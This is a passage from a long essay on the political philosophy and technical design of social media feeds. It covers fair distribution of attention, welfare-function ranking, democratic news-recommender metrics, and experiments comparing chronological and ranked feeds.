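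Such a public needs accurate information, and its members need to know that others have it. It also needs private channels where people can develop ideas before defending them openly. Its members have to find one another, which is easier when many of them attend to the same thing and know that others are too. They must also tolerate and trust one another enough to act together after disagreeing, though Lazar does not ask them to argue politely or appeal to the common good.

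A feed can help people find one another without making them effective. Lazar cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's argument that movements that start on Twitter often achieve little. A group can also gain power without making its town more civically robust. If one party's supporters used the feed to win favours from the council while the council ignored everyone else, Lazar would say they had captured power for themselves.

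### Fair shares for speakers and audiences

Attention benefits both the people who receive it and the people who give it. Lazar proposes a separate principle for each group, adapting both from the work of the political philosopher John Rawls.

For speakers, Lazar borrows Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which covers jobs and public offices. Not everyone wants a large audience, just as not everyone wants to be a judge. The distribution of attention should reflect people's talent and effort, and it should not depend on morally irrelevant facts such as race, especially where those facts already put people at a disadvantage. The principle does not require equal audiences, and Griffin notes that making everyone equally visible would defeat the purpose of a recommender system.

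Current feeds probably fall short of this principle. Griffin describes how a few accounts get huge visibility while most get very little, and how early engagement leads to more recommendations, which bring more engagement. She also cites studies suggesting that recommendations favour larger media organisations and that race, class, disability and appearance affect who succeeds as an influencer.

The principle is hard to apply because a platform needs some way to recognise talent. Suppose two carpenters make equally good videos about hanging a door, but one has a foreign accent, and prejudice makes every viewer slightly less likely to like his video. The predicted chance of a like is 0.09 for his video and 0.10 for the other. If the feed has room for only one of them and ranks by predicted likes, the other carpenter gets every view. The platform has mistaken its audience's prejudice for a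 lack of talent, and a 10 per cent gap in predicted likes has excluded him completely. To avoid this, the platform would need evidence of merit that does not come from engagement, such as ratings by people who had read only a transcript.

For audiences, Lazar starts from Rawls's view that inequalities of income and wealth should benefit the worst-off, but he gives priority to groups disadvantaged by society's structure. Members of these groups should not have worse prospects of gaining knowledge, community and the other goods because of their social position. He reasons that past disadvantage calls for redress and that feeds will otherwise tend to add to it. For instance, speakers of a minority language might get poor information about an election because a platform's models have learned mostly from the majority's behaviour.

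Lazar says he has no space for a long defence of giving priority to disadvantaged groups, but the idea needs one. A lonely man who belongs to no disadvantaged group may be as badly served by his feed as anyone who does. To favour certain groups, a platform would also have to learn or guess who belongs to them, which could harm people who have reason to hide their membership.

Rawls gives fair opportunity priority over the distribution of income, but Lazar sees no reason to give speakers similar priority over audiences. In his view, a platform should consider distributing attention less equally among speakers if audiences would gain a great deal from it. He applies the same standard of fairness to burdens. A platform that relies on blocking to deal with abuse leaves the work to the victims, who often already belong to disadvantaged groups.

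### Whether anyone has a right to be heard

In *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*, a 2021 chapter that Lazar quotes, Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung defend a right to a fair opportunity for expression, but hold that this "is not a right to have others listen". Their position is appealing because a person's attention seems to be her own. Lazar's own defence of free speech starts from people's authority over their thoughts, which surely includes authority over what they attend to.

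Lazar replies that people have a right to take part in the publics that concern them, and that this right means little without an opportunity to reach an audience. He adds that taking others seriously as equals means that at least some people must not ignore them without cause. The resulting right to be listened to is, he says, defeasible, so other considerations can outweigh it and speakers can forfeit it by what they say. The matching duty is imperfect, like a duty to give to charity. People must listen to some others some of the time, but they can choose whom and when.

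An imperfect duty is hard to reconcile with a right. If no particular resident of the town has to watch the Roma families' videos, the families cannot accuse any particular resident of wronging them by scrolling past. But they can accuse the platform, which decides whether anyone is shown the videos. The most defensible version of Lazar's right is therefore a claim on the platform to a fair chance of an audience. This may bring his view close to Cohen and Fung's, depending on how much they include in a fair opportunity for expression. This version of the right still rules out a feed that lets everyone post and then hides some people's posts for no good reason.

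A feed could accommodate a modest right of this kind. Suppose 1,000 residents each write one post a day and see thirty-five. That makes 35,000 views, and guaranteeing every post ten of them would use 10,000, or about 29 per cent. Nobody could claim a large audience by right, since the average post can have only thirty-five viewers. The choice of viewers would also matter. For a post with evidence of unlawful searches, one member of the council's police committee might be a more valuable audience than ten people who open the app for football results. Cohen is among the commentators in Lazar's forthcoming book, where the two may continue their dispute.

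### From one user to a community

Most recommender systems select the post that suits a given user now. Lazar wants the selection also to depend on which post, shown to that user now, would best serve communicative justice in the user's community. He calls this a move from local to global optimisation.

A local objective ranks posts for each resident of the town separately. If every resident is more likely to enjoy a joke than a video of a police search, it will show all of them the joke. Each choice fits the resident's predicted tastes, but together the choices mean that hardly anyone learns about the searches, and the few who do don't know whether their neighbours know. A global objective could account for what would happen if sixty residents saw the video in the same week and discussed it. Lazar admits that nobody yet knows how best to direct collective attention in this way. His concern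 about collective effects also makes him sceptical of middleware, third-party software that lets users choose how to rank their own feeds.

Fairness among speakers also requires a global view. Whether a carpenter has had his fair share of attention depends on what thousands of other people have seen, and a score for one post and one viewer doesn't include that information.

### Putting fair exposure into the objective

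Economists use welfare functions to combine many people's gains into one number, and Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, apply the method to recommender systems. For exponents above zero, their function is:

welfare = (1 − λ) × (sum over users of uᵃ) + λ × (sum over creators of vᵇ)

Here u is the value a user gets from their recommendations, and v is the exposure a creator gets, with higher places in the feed counting for more. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of creators against users. The exponents a and b set how strongly the function favours the worse-off. With an exponent of 1, the function adds everyone's gains. With an exponent below 1, such as 0.5 (the square root), each further gain counts for less.

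Suppose two creators share 100 views.

| Split of views | Plain sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10.00 |
| 90 and 10 | 100 | 12.65 |
| 60 and 40 | 100 | 14.07 |
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 14.14 |

A plain sum of views gives every split of the same total the same score, while a sum of square roots gives more equal splits a higher score. When one creator has 90 views and another has 10, one more view adds 0.154 to the square-root score if it goes to the less-seen creator and 0.053 if it goes to the other. Do and Usunier (2023), in *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*, compare a creator who has ten views with one who has 10 million. Under the square root, an extra view for the first adds nearly a thousand times as much to the score as one for the second.

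A live feed can spread exposure more evenly without much extra computing. Do and Usunier describe an algorithm that predicts what the current user will like, adds a bonus to items that had little exposure in earlier sessions, and sorts by the total. X uses a cruder version of the same idea when it boosts little-seen posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers.

### What audiences pay

Giving one creator more exposure usually leaves less for another, and often makes the audience worse off. Suppose each of 100 users sees one video. A video by the first creator is worth 1 to a user, and a video by the second is worth 0.8 on average. For simplicity, the exponent is 1 for users and 0.5 for creators.

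| Split of views | Value to audience | Score for creators | Welfare, λ = 0.5 | Welfare, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10.00 | 55.00 | 19.00 |
| 90 and 10 | 98 | 12.65 | 55.32 | 21.18 |
| 60 and 40 | 92 | 14.07 | 53.04 | 21.86 |
| 50 and 50 | 90 | 14.14 | 52.07 | 21.73 |

The best of these splits is 90 and 10 when λ is 0.5, and 60 and 40 when λ is 0.9. The second split gives the audience 8 per cent less value than it could have had. The mathematics does not determine which λ is right, and Do and colleagues leave the choice to whoever runs the system. Even a λ of 0.5 does not mean that users and creators count equally, because the value of a video to a viewer and the square root of a creator's views have no common unit.

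Personalisation can reduce what viewers lose when a platform divides attention more fairly, provided the platform uses it for that purpose. Suppose forty of the viewers value the second creator's videos at 0.95 and the other sixty at 0.7, which still averages 0.8. If the platform splits the views 60 and 40 at random, the total value to the audience is 92. If it shows the second creator to the forty who value those videos at 0.95, and the first creator to the rest, the total is 98.

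Do and colleagues also propose a test for unfair rankings. They order people from worst-off to best-off and add up what the worst-off person has, then the worst-off two, and so on. A ranking fails if another ranking does at least as well in all these sums, for both users and creators, and better in at least one. A ranking that gives two users 3 each therefore fails if another could give them 3 and 7 without making creators worse off, even though the first is more equal, because the equality helps nobody.

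Maximising the function provably passes this test whenever both exponents are below 1 and both sides have some weight. Other methods can fail it. One popular rule, which gives creators exposure in proportion to how much users value their work, in some cases both leaves users worse off and makes exposure more unequal. On dating sites and similar services, where the system recommends users to one another, requiring equal benefits can leave everyone with nothing.

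In tests by Do and colleagues on listening records from about 1,900 users of the music site Last.fm, the method gave listeners more value than three alternatives when exposure had to be fairly equal. The researchers measured inequality by the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1 when one creator gets all the exposure. When they used the standard deviation instead, a rival method designed around that measure did better.

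Helping the worst-off users can greatly reduce the total benefit to all users. Do and colleagues tested software that suggested people who might follow each other, using follower links among 13,000 Twitter users. When they lowered the exponent from 1 to −5, which strongly favours the worst-off, the combined benefit to the worst-off tenth rose from 120 to 280, while the total for all users fell from about 17,000 to 6,400. The total fell by about 66 units for each unit the worst-off tenth gained. Few people would accept that trade-off, though milder exponents reduce the total much less.

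All of these tests treated predicted preferences as true ones. Do and colleagues warn that real platforms observe only proxies such as clicks and likes, and that their method requires comparing one person's benefit with another's. If one user clicks on everything and another clicks only on what she loves, a system that measures benefit by clicks will wrongly treat the second user as badly served.

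### Exposure is only part of communicative justice

A welfare function of this kind counts every view as a benefit to the person seen. Lazar notes that negative attention can be very harmful, and a shopkeeper whose neighbours share clips of his stammer would prefer fewer views. The function also rewards splitting views across accounts. One account with 100 views scores 10, but two accounts with 50 views each score 14.14 together, so a spammer could gain by opening more accounts. A platform would have to decide which attention counts as a benefit and which accounts belong to the same person.

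The function also does not match Lazar's principle for speakers. It pushes exposure towards equality whether a creator lacks an audience because of prejudice or because his videos are dull. It fits the principle for audiences only roughly, since it favours users with low benefits whatever group they belong to. Do and colleagues describe an extension to groups, which would fit that principle better.

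Civic robustness may require increasing returns to attention rather than diminishing ones. Suppose a town has to boil its water, and the residents will force the council to repair the pipes only if eighty of them see a warning. With 100 views to divide between the warning and a recipe, a square-root objective would give each fifty, leaving the warning thirty short. The public sometimes needs attention to be concentrated, while fairness among speakers favours spreading it out. Lazar wants both, so his objective would need a term for each and a way to decide when a warning matters more than equal exposure.

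Griffin objects more broadly that social justice also concerns how a society organises work, culture and political participation, an argument she draws from the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser. A platform might give women and men equal visibility while making all of them compete on terms that suit advertisers. She calls the ideal behind such reforms "market justice", Margaret Somers's term for the belief that efficient markets inherently produce fair results. Griffin wants platforms to select content on grounds other than its commercial value and to give people a collective say in that selection.

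Lazar shares much of this concern, since he wants platforms to stop relying on engagement and surveillance for profit. He also concedes that fairness within an unjust setting can make the setting look acceptable. In his example, dividing work fairly among enslaved people would implicitly condone their enslavement. He answers that a better public sphere can help people organise against the wider injustice. Whether it does will depend on civic robustness, which exposure formulas leave out.

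### Engagement and the trust that justice needs

A feed might also affect whether citizens are willing to treat one another justly outside the feed. In *The Commodification of Attention, Distrust & Resentment*, Benton (2025) argues that ranking by engagement threatens the trust that, in Rawls's theory, a just society depends on.

Rawls thought that free people will always disagree about religion and how to live. He also thought a just society can last only if they cooperate on fair terms anyway, which each will do only if they trust others to do the same. In Paige Benton's account of Rawls, children learn this trust from their parents, then in schools, churches and other groups with shared rules, and finally extend it to fellow citizens with whom they may have little else in common. The trust strengthens as they see others doing their part.

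Benton argues that engagement ranking makes citizens less willing to offer one another fair terms. Posts that provoke anger or fear hold people's attention, so the feed shows more of them, including posts by people who reject the equality of their fellow citizens. Readers come to see such people as a threat, and some stop offering fair terms because they expect none in return. Others keep to the rules only until they have the power to change them, which Rawls considered too unstable a basis for a just society.

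Benton claims that engagement ranking makes distrust worse, though she does not blame technology for the whole problem and says repeatedly that her claim needs empirical research. Black Americans who protest against police violence and white Christians who feel that others have jumped the queue both had grievances before social media. Benton considers the protesters entitled to the equal treatment they demand, while the second group may resent the loss of a privilege.

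Some of her evidence is weak. She relies on a 2012 study of *New York Times* articles by Berger and Milkman, in which an article one standard deviation angrier than another had 34 per cent higher odds of reaching the most-emailed list. She later describes this as a 34 per cent higher engagement rate, which is a different quantity. The study also did not examine a social media feed, and awe raised the odds by 30 per cent, so the effect was hardly unique to anger. The experiment by Milli's team supports her better, since it found that Twitter's ranking showed people angrier and more hostile political posts than a chronological feed did.

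There is less evidence that such posts reduce trust. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a slight rise in general trust, as Benton would predict, but trusting people in general is different from trusting political opponents to keep to fair terms. The experiment also did not test whether participants became more willing to cooperate with those opponents.

Even a reliable way to raise trust would not always serve justice. Rawls's citizens trust one another because they see others honouring fair terms, so their trust has a basis. Where a feed exaggerates how many people are hateful, correcting it would remove unwarranted distrust. But Benton accepts that marginalised people can have good reasons for distrust, and the Roma families do. A feed that hid their videos might raise the town's trust in its police without making the police more trustworthy.

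## Public deliberation as the objective

Deliberative theories of democracy give a central role to public argument, such as residents debating the evidence on whether their police deserve trust. On these theories, a majority vote has authority partly because people could exchange reasons before they voted. A platform that accepted this view would rank posts by what they contribute to public debate.

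Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher most closely associated with deliberative democracy, states its two conditions in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022). Everyone a decision may affect should take part as an equal. Before deciding, they should also discuss the relevant topics, the necessary information and the possible solutions, with arguments for and against. Habermas thinks only parliaments and other state bodies can come close to meeting both conditions. Public debate produces no binding decisions, but it is the only place where all citizens can form opinions before they vote, and how well it informs them depends largely on the media.

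Cohen and Fung (2021) add in *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere* that citizens need widely shared norms about how to treat one another in debate, as well as equal rights and opportunities to communicate.

These conditions suggest four aims for a feed:

- to favour posts that give reasons over posts that only state a position
- to show people arguments against their own views
- to direct many people to the same important topics, since a town cannot debate a plan that few residents have heard of
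- to give people an equal chance to contribute, whatever their status

A bridging feed might not promote deliberation, because a post about the town fair can please both parties without containing an argument. A deliberative feed would show people a well-argued case for higher taxes even if they disliked it.

### Four theories of democracy, four feeds

Deliberation is only one account of what democracy requires of citizens. Natali Helberger, a media law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, compares four accounts and derives a different task for news recommenders from each. In *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues turn these accounts into design criteria.

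Liberal theorists put individual freedom first and expect comparatively little of citizens. A liberal recommender matches each reader's tastes in content and style. A feed of mostly cat videos is acceptable if the reader freely chose it, but the recommender should still include news about prominent issues, especially near an election.

Participatory theorists expect citizens to help their community thrive. They accept that readers may get different articles, but want those articles to cover the same topics, suit each reader's level, and represent the main viewpoints in proportion to how widely they are held in society.

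Deliberative theorists think that people form their political preferences partly through discussion. A recommender based on this view picks topics at the centre of public debate, gives competing views equal space and favours an impartial, rational tone.

Critical theorists object that a calm tone can hide inequality. Their recommender promotes marginalised people and makes room for emotional or provocative posts.

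Suppose a town council plans to cancel the night bus. Tom drives everywhere, follows football and rarely reads about politics. Four posts about the plan could appear in his feed, and their order might depend on which theory the feed follows.

| Post | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clip on how football fans will get home after evening matches | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
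| A plain guide to the plan, with the date of the public meeting | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| An angry video by a hospital cleaner who would have to walk home at 3 a.m. | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A long debate between two councillors about the costs | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If Tom took the bus home from a night shift, the liberal order would probably change completely and the other three would hardly change.

### From theories to measures

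Vrijenhoek and colleagues propose five measures for checking which theory, if any, a recommender serves.

| Measure | What it describes | What the theories favour |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | How well recommendations fit a reader's past choices of topic and difficulty | Liberal: a close fit. Participatory: a close fit in difficulty |
| Fragmentation | How much topics differ between readers | Participatory and deliberative: little difference |
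| Activation | How emotional the articles are | Deliberative: low. Critical: high |
| Representation | The mix of viewpoints | Participatory: as in society. Deliberative: equal |
| Alternative voices | The presence of marginalised people | Critical: high |

*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) notes that the original measures ignored an article's position in the list and lacked a common form. In 2022, Vrijenhoek and other researchers introduced RADio, a framework that addresses both problems. It treats each measure as a distance between two distributions, such as the viewpoints in a feed and the viewpoints among all available articles. It gives more weight to articles near the top because readers are more likely to see them.

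RADio's distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = H(M) − ½ × (H(P) + H(Q))

H(P) = −Σ P(x) × log₂ P(x)

P is the rank-weighted mix in the feed, Q is the mix that designers compare it with, and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a mix is spread. With two viewpoints, entropy is 0 when one viewpoint has all the space and 1 when each has half. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

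Suppose a feed has four posts about the bus, two for closing it and two against. A simple discount gives the first post a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and the fourth ¼. If both posts in favour come first, they have 1.5 of the total weight of 2.083, or 72 per cent. Compared with an equal split, the average mix is 61 per cent in favour and 39 per cent against, so:

divergence = 0.9648 − ½ × (0.8555 + 1) = 0.037

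The last column compares the same feeds with an 80–20 split, which might be the balance of opinion in the town.

| Order of posts | Weighted share in favour | Divergence from 50–50 | Divergence from 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, for, against, against | 72% | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| For, against, against, for | 60% | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| For, for, for, for | 100% | 0.311 | 0.108 |

A deliberative designer who wants equal space would choose the second order, while a participatory designer who wants proportional space would choose the first. The same formula measures fragmentation if P and Q are the topics two readers see, and calibration if Q is the reader's own history.

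*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that a divergence score is not inherently good or bad. Someone must set a target before the scores can be used to rank anything. *D-RDW* (2025), which compares news recommenders on stored data, lists a target value for each measure.

Measures can also fail to match the theory behind them. *Democratizing News Recommenders* measures "alternative voices" by how far the framing of recommended articles differs from that of articles the user has already read. A banker's column on the savings from cutting the bus service could therefore count as an alternative voice for Tom just because he never reads about finance, although critical theorists had people like the cleaner in mind.

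A balanced mix also does not guarantee a well-informed debate. In *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025), the legal scholar Aziz Huq asks what balance would require if one party relied more often on false claims. If the council's supporters have invented their figures for the cost of the bus, an equal split still gives those figures half the space.

### Steering a feed towards a chosen mix

Once editors have chosen a target, they need a way to move recommendations towards it. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, present a method called NAILS that works without retraining the prediction model. When each article belongs to one category, the rule is:

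new probability ∝ old probability × (target share of the category ÷ current share of the category)

The ∝ sign means the software then rescales each reader's probabilities to add up to 1. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the adjustment to apply.

Suppose a site has two readers. Its model predicts that 95 per cent of the first reader's clicks and 65 per cent of the second's will go to articles in favour of closing the bus service. The average is 80 per cent, and the editors want it to be 50. NAILS multiplies the probability of each article in favour by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and of each article against by 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. It then rescales each reader's probabilities to sum to 1. Articles in favour now make up 83 per cent of the total for the first reader and 32 per cent for the second, an average of 57 per cent.

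The site overall is now fairly close to its target, but the first reader still gets few opposing arguments. The site could match its target exactly even if one reader saw only articles in favour and another saw only articles against. That might satisfy a publisher that wants to give every subject adequate coverage, but a deliberative feed needs a target for each reader.

Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on stored data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, using article categories rather than viewpoints, such as crime, sport and opinion. They tried to match either the category mix of the articles that editors had made available or an equal share for each category. They scored each reader's top ten articles by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. CaliRec, an older method, builds each list article by article to fit the target.

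| Target | No steering | NAILS at its best | CaliRec at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mix | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 4.87 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

CaliRec came far closer for individual readers. When the researchers pooled all readers' recommendations, NAILS did better on the editors' mix, which fits its purpose of steering the site as a whole. Another version of NAILS, which draws articles at random according to their probabilities, scored about 2.0 on the editors' mix. Almost all of that improvement came from the random draw, since this version scored 2.06 with no steering.

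Steering towards the editors' mix slightly improved the model's ability to rank clicked articles above unclicked ones, while steering towards equal shares generally reduced it. The effect on engagement therefore depends on the target, though only a live test could show how readers would respond over time.

Lucien Heitz and colleagues have run some of the few experiments with actual readers. *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022) used a purpose-built news app and found that politically diverse recommendations served readers about as well as recommendations based on their preferences. Diverse recommendations were also associated with greater tolerance of opposing views, especially among conservatives. Their *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (2023) linked exposure to small parties with better knowledge of those parties' candidates. The evidence from social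 media is less encouraging, since adding reliable news to people's feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not significantly improve their knowledge of the news.

### Who benefits from rules of debate

A feed that rewards reasoned argument may favour people who have learned to sound reasonable. Lazar raises this objection, drawing on Nancy Fraser and Iris Marion Young. He thinks that whether a case comes across as a reasoned appeal to the common good may depend as much on rhetorical skill as on the merits of the case. Privileged people will generally find norms of reasoned argument easier to meet than those who want to overturn their privilege. For example, a councillor with a press officer can produce a measured statement more easily than a cleaner filming herself after a night shift.

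In studies of juries, women, non-white people and poorer jurors spoke less often than well-off white men and were interrupted more. But Alice Siu, of Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy, presents evidence that more skilled or higher-status participants do not have more influence in face-to-face discussions when organisers structure them to put people on a more equal footing. Such structure is hard to reproduce in a feed, where strangers come and go and nobody makes sure quiet people get a turn.

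Calls for civility can also protect people who have done wrong. The philosopher Joe Saunders sees a good case for kinder communication online, but he also sees a good objection, which is that calls for it can placate serious resistance to power. If other residents notice the plan because of the cleaner's anger, a feed that ranks her video lower for its tone helps the council.

Cohen and Fung partly answer this in a passage that Lazar quotes. They define civility as being ready to explain how one's proposals fit democratic values such as liberty, equality and the general welfare, and to listen to other people's reasonable views. They distinguish it from good manners and from anything the law demands. If the cleaner shouts that her taxes pay for the roads and that people without cars have an equal claim to get home safely, she has given a reason based on democratic values, and her tone does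 not count against her.

The reply is a stronger defense of the norm than of a ranking rule. The deliberative recommender in *Recommenders with a mission* ranks content higher when its style is impartial and rational, so it would rank her video lower even though she meets Cohen and Fung's standard. A fairer rule would have to detect reasons regardless of tone, accent or grammar, and its designers would need to check whether it underrated particular groups.

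Lazar would drop the norm altogether, calling such standards "surplus to requirements". He considers mutual tolerance and trust enough. This is a more realistic aim for a large platform, but it gives up part of what deliberation should provide, because people can tolerate and trust each other while basing their votes on false information.

In *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere* (2023), a response to Habermas, Cohen and Fung argue that digital communication will fulfil its democratic potential only if participants take more responsibility for how they communicate. They do not expect platforms to create a deliberative public by themselves. For example, a platform can show a user a council debate, but the user has to consider whether the side they dislike has a point.

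### Conflict that argument cannot settle

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict is a permanent part of politics rather than a sign that people have reasoned badly. She wants opponents to fight for incompatible programmes while accepting each other's right to do so. The dispute over the bus may be this kind of conflict. If the bus closed, drivers would pay lower taxes and cleaners would lose their ride home, and both groups may already understand this. A feed that favoured posts seeking consensus could make the dispute look like a misunderstanding.

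This counts against the recommender that Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe, which aims for people to reach a consensus or agree on values. It counts less against Habermas, who expects public debate to produce several competing opinions and allows majorities to decide among them. A feed based on his view could show each side's best arguments without rewarding posts for bringing the sides together.

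Patberg (2025), in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?*, asks whether deliberation is the right goal for social media. Platforms can also support information, activism, voting and representation, and a design that helps with one may hinder another. He criticises reformers for proposing new designs before settling which of these matters most. He argues that platforms should mainly help people outside the centres of power to put problems before parliaments and governments. On that view, the cleaner's video should rank high if it might make the council reconsider, even if it adds little to a balanced debate.

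### When most posts are not news

The five measures were designed for a newspaper's website and would be harder to apply to a social media feed. A newspaper's editors have already selected the articles, so the mix of available articles is a plausible standard. On X, anyone can add posts. If a bus company opened a thousand accounts to praise the closure, a feed that represented viewpoints in proportion to the available posts would show residents more praise.

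Many posts also have no viewpoint to represent. A platform could leave jokes and holiday photographs alone and apply the measures only to politics, which makes up a few per cent of what people see. But Lazar doubts that anyone can keep political communication separate, because people eventually use every public medium for it. TikTok became an important place for politics despite its reputation for entertainment. A comedian's sketch about waiting for a bus that never comes could influence more residents than the councillors' debate, but software might label the sketch as humour and ignore it.

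Exposure to opposing arguments also doesn't guarantee deliberation. All five measures describe the posts in a feed, so a feed could score perfectly on them while its users scrolled past every opposing argument or read each one only to mock it in a reply.

### Separate islands for democratic ranking

If large commercial feeds are a poor setting for deliberation, reformers could build better settings elsewhere. Huq proposes "islands of algorithmic integrity", platforms that serve public knowledge and debate without exploiting or manipulating their users. He takes the idea from research on effective public agencies in otherwise corrupt states. The Indian Institutes of Technology, for example, protect their mission by choosing students and teachers on academic merit. They also discourage politicians from interfering by pointing to the local jobs they create. Huq concludes from such cases that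 an island needs both leaders committed to its purpose and ways to resist outsiders who want to use it for their own gain.

Huq's two online examples are Wikipedia and the BBC. A charitable foundation owns Wikipedia's assets, and the BBC's charter sets its public purposes, so neither has to maximise profit. At the BBC, editors work with data scientists on recommender systems and give continuing feedback on whether the results fit the organisation's values. An employee of another European public broadcaster described a system that identifies people who get narrow, one-sided news and recommends them more varied material. Huq argues that a company exposed to takeover could not protect such practices for long, and cites Twitter's decline after Elon Musk bought it as a warning.

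He acknowledges that neither example is a typical social platform or is as large as X or Instagram. His plan also assumes that small, healthy sites can grow, and he concedes that anything less than a complete reorganisation of the digital public sphere may fail.

The people who do most to damage public debate may also stay away. Huq thinks the evidence of political harm to typical users is weak and worries more about small groups at the extremes. He cites a study in which 0.3 per cent of Twitter users accounted for four-fifths of the false news on the platform. He doubts that such people would choose a feed without profiling, an option European law gives them. They have even less reason to move to a site built for careful argument. Such a site could still improve debate among those who join, but to reach everyone else it would need a connection to the places they already use or to decisions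 they care about. Patberg describes a proposal to connect debate to decisions, Hélène Landemore's "Citizenbook", a non-profit network that would register every citizen at birth and link online discussions to political decisions.

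## Whether a feed can avoid value judgments, and who may make them

A feed ranked for public deliberation suits people who think politics should consist of reasoned argument. Others think politics is mainly about standing by their own side, and some open an app to get away from it. People disagree just as reasonably about what makes a life go well and what counts as a fair share of attention. A company that ranks posts by one of these values imposes it on users who reject it, so some critics conclude that platforms should not rank by any of them.

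This neutrality objection also applies to engagement ranking, because engineers have to decide which behaviours count toward a post's score. The objection succeeds only if a platform can order posts without judging which ones deserve attention. The chronological feed is the usual candidate for such an order.

### The case for newest first

A chronological feed depends only on who wrote a post and when. The reader chooses the accounts and nobody judges what they write, so an employee cannot move down a post he finds distasteful, nor can an owner move up his own posts to get a bigger audience. Lazar alludes to owners promoting themselves when he mentions that X's chief executive complained about getting too little attention, after which his posts seem to have gone to the top of everyone's feed.

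A reader can also easily check that the feed follows the rule by looking at the times on the posts, whereas almost nobody could reconstruct a score built from sixty predictions. And the platform can rank her feed without recording what she lingers on.

Defenders of the chronological feed can argue that people who disagree about which posts are best can all accept showing the newest posts first, much as customers who disagree about whose errand is most urgent can all accept a queue. This argument doesn't require the newest posts to be the best.

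### Why newest first still takes sides

Lazar replies that a chronological feed favours people who post often, leaves readers to do the filtering, and gives up the power to direct shared attention. A reader who follows 200 accounts that post three times a day on average gets 600 posts a day, or 25 an hour if they arrive evenly. If she reads the latest 35 at 8 a.m., she gets back only as far as 6.36. She misses the video a hospital cleaner posted at 3 a.m., but sees at least one post from a news site that posts every hour.

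The reader could scroll back through another ninety posts to find the video, or unfollow the news site. Either way, she does the sorting that a recommender system would have done. A warning to boil the town's water would reach only the residents who looked soon after it appeared, unless someone kept reposting it.

Newest first may be neutral in what it considers, and no rule could have equal results for everyone, but a platform still has to choose it over other rules that ignore content. The platform could instead pick thirty-five of the 200 accounts at random and show one post from each, which would give the cleaner and the news site the same 17.5 per cent chance of appearing. Under newest first, the news site is certain to appear, and someone who posts once a day at a random time has a chance of about 6 per cent. The platform needs a reason to choose between these two rules, such as that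 fresh news matters more than hearing from everyone, and that reason is a value judgment.

Finding a neutral baseline for measuring favouritism is no easier. Lazar asks what it means for a platform to "amplify" a post. It could mean that more people see the post than see an average one, than would have seen it if the platform had made different choices, or than would have seen it on the author's own server. By the last definition, every post on the platform is amplified. He compares this to a noticeboard outside a village shop, which gives every notice an audience it would not otherwise have had.

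Neutrality works better as a limit on power than as a complete theory of ranking. If people have good reason to distrust whoever controls a feed, they may prefer a crude rule, such as chronological order, that the controller can't manipulate. The downside of that choice depends on how a chronological feed affects its users.

### What happened when platforms removed the ranking

The largest test took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran it with Meta, which owns both apps, and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They randomly assigned consenting users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranking for three months. The samples included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

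People with the chronological feed used the apps less. Those who kept the usual ranking spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, or about a fifth less time than the first group. On Instagram the figures were 107 and 84 per cent, or about a tenth less time.

Few people would regard the changes in content as wholly good or bad. Political posts increased on both apps. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, uncivil posts fell by nearly half, and users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Even so, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, disagreement on issues or political knowledge.

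Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which changed the ranked feed during the experiment, so that feed may have looked better than it would have in an ordinary month. Participants' friends also mostly kept the usual ranking, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a whole country switched.

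An experiment on X produced a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and some of their opinions shifted to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The ranked feed showed people more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news media.

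Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. A chronological feed can therefore still show the effects of an earlier ranking. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization. Stray and colleagues cite this result alongside Meta's when explaining why they tested new rankings instead of removing ranking.

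These results weaken the argument that a chronological feed would reduce political hostility. They don't affect the argument that it would restrain platform owners, which the shift on X arguably strengthens. But if people want a feed to do more than restrain owners, someone has to choose an objective for it.

### The company as editor

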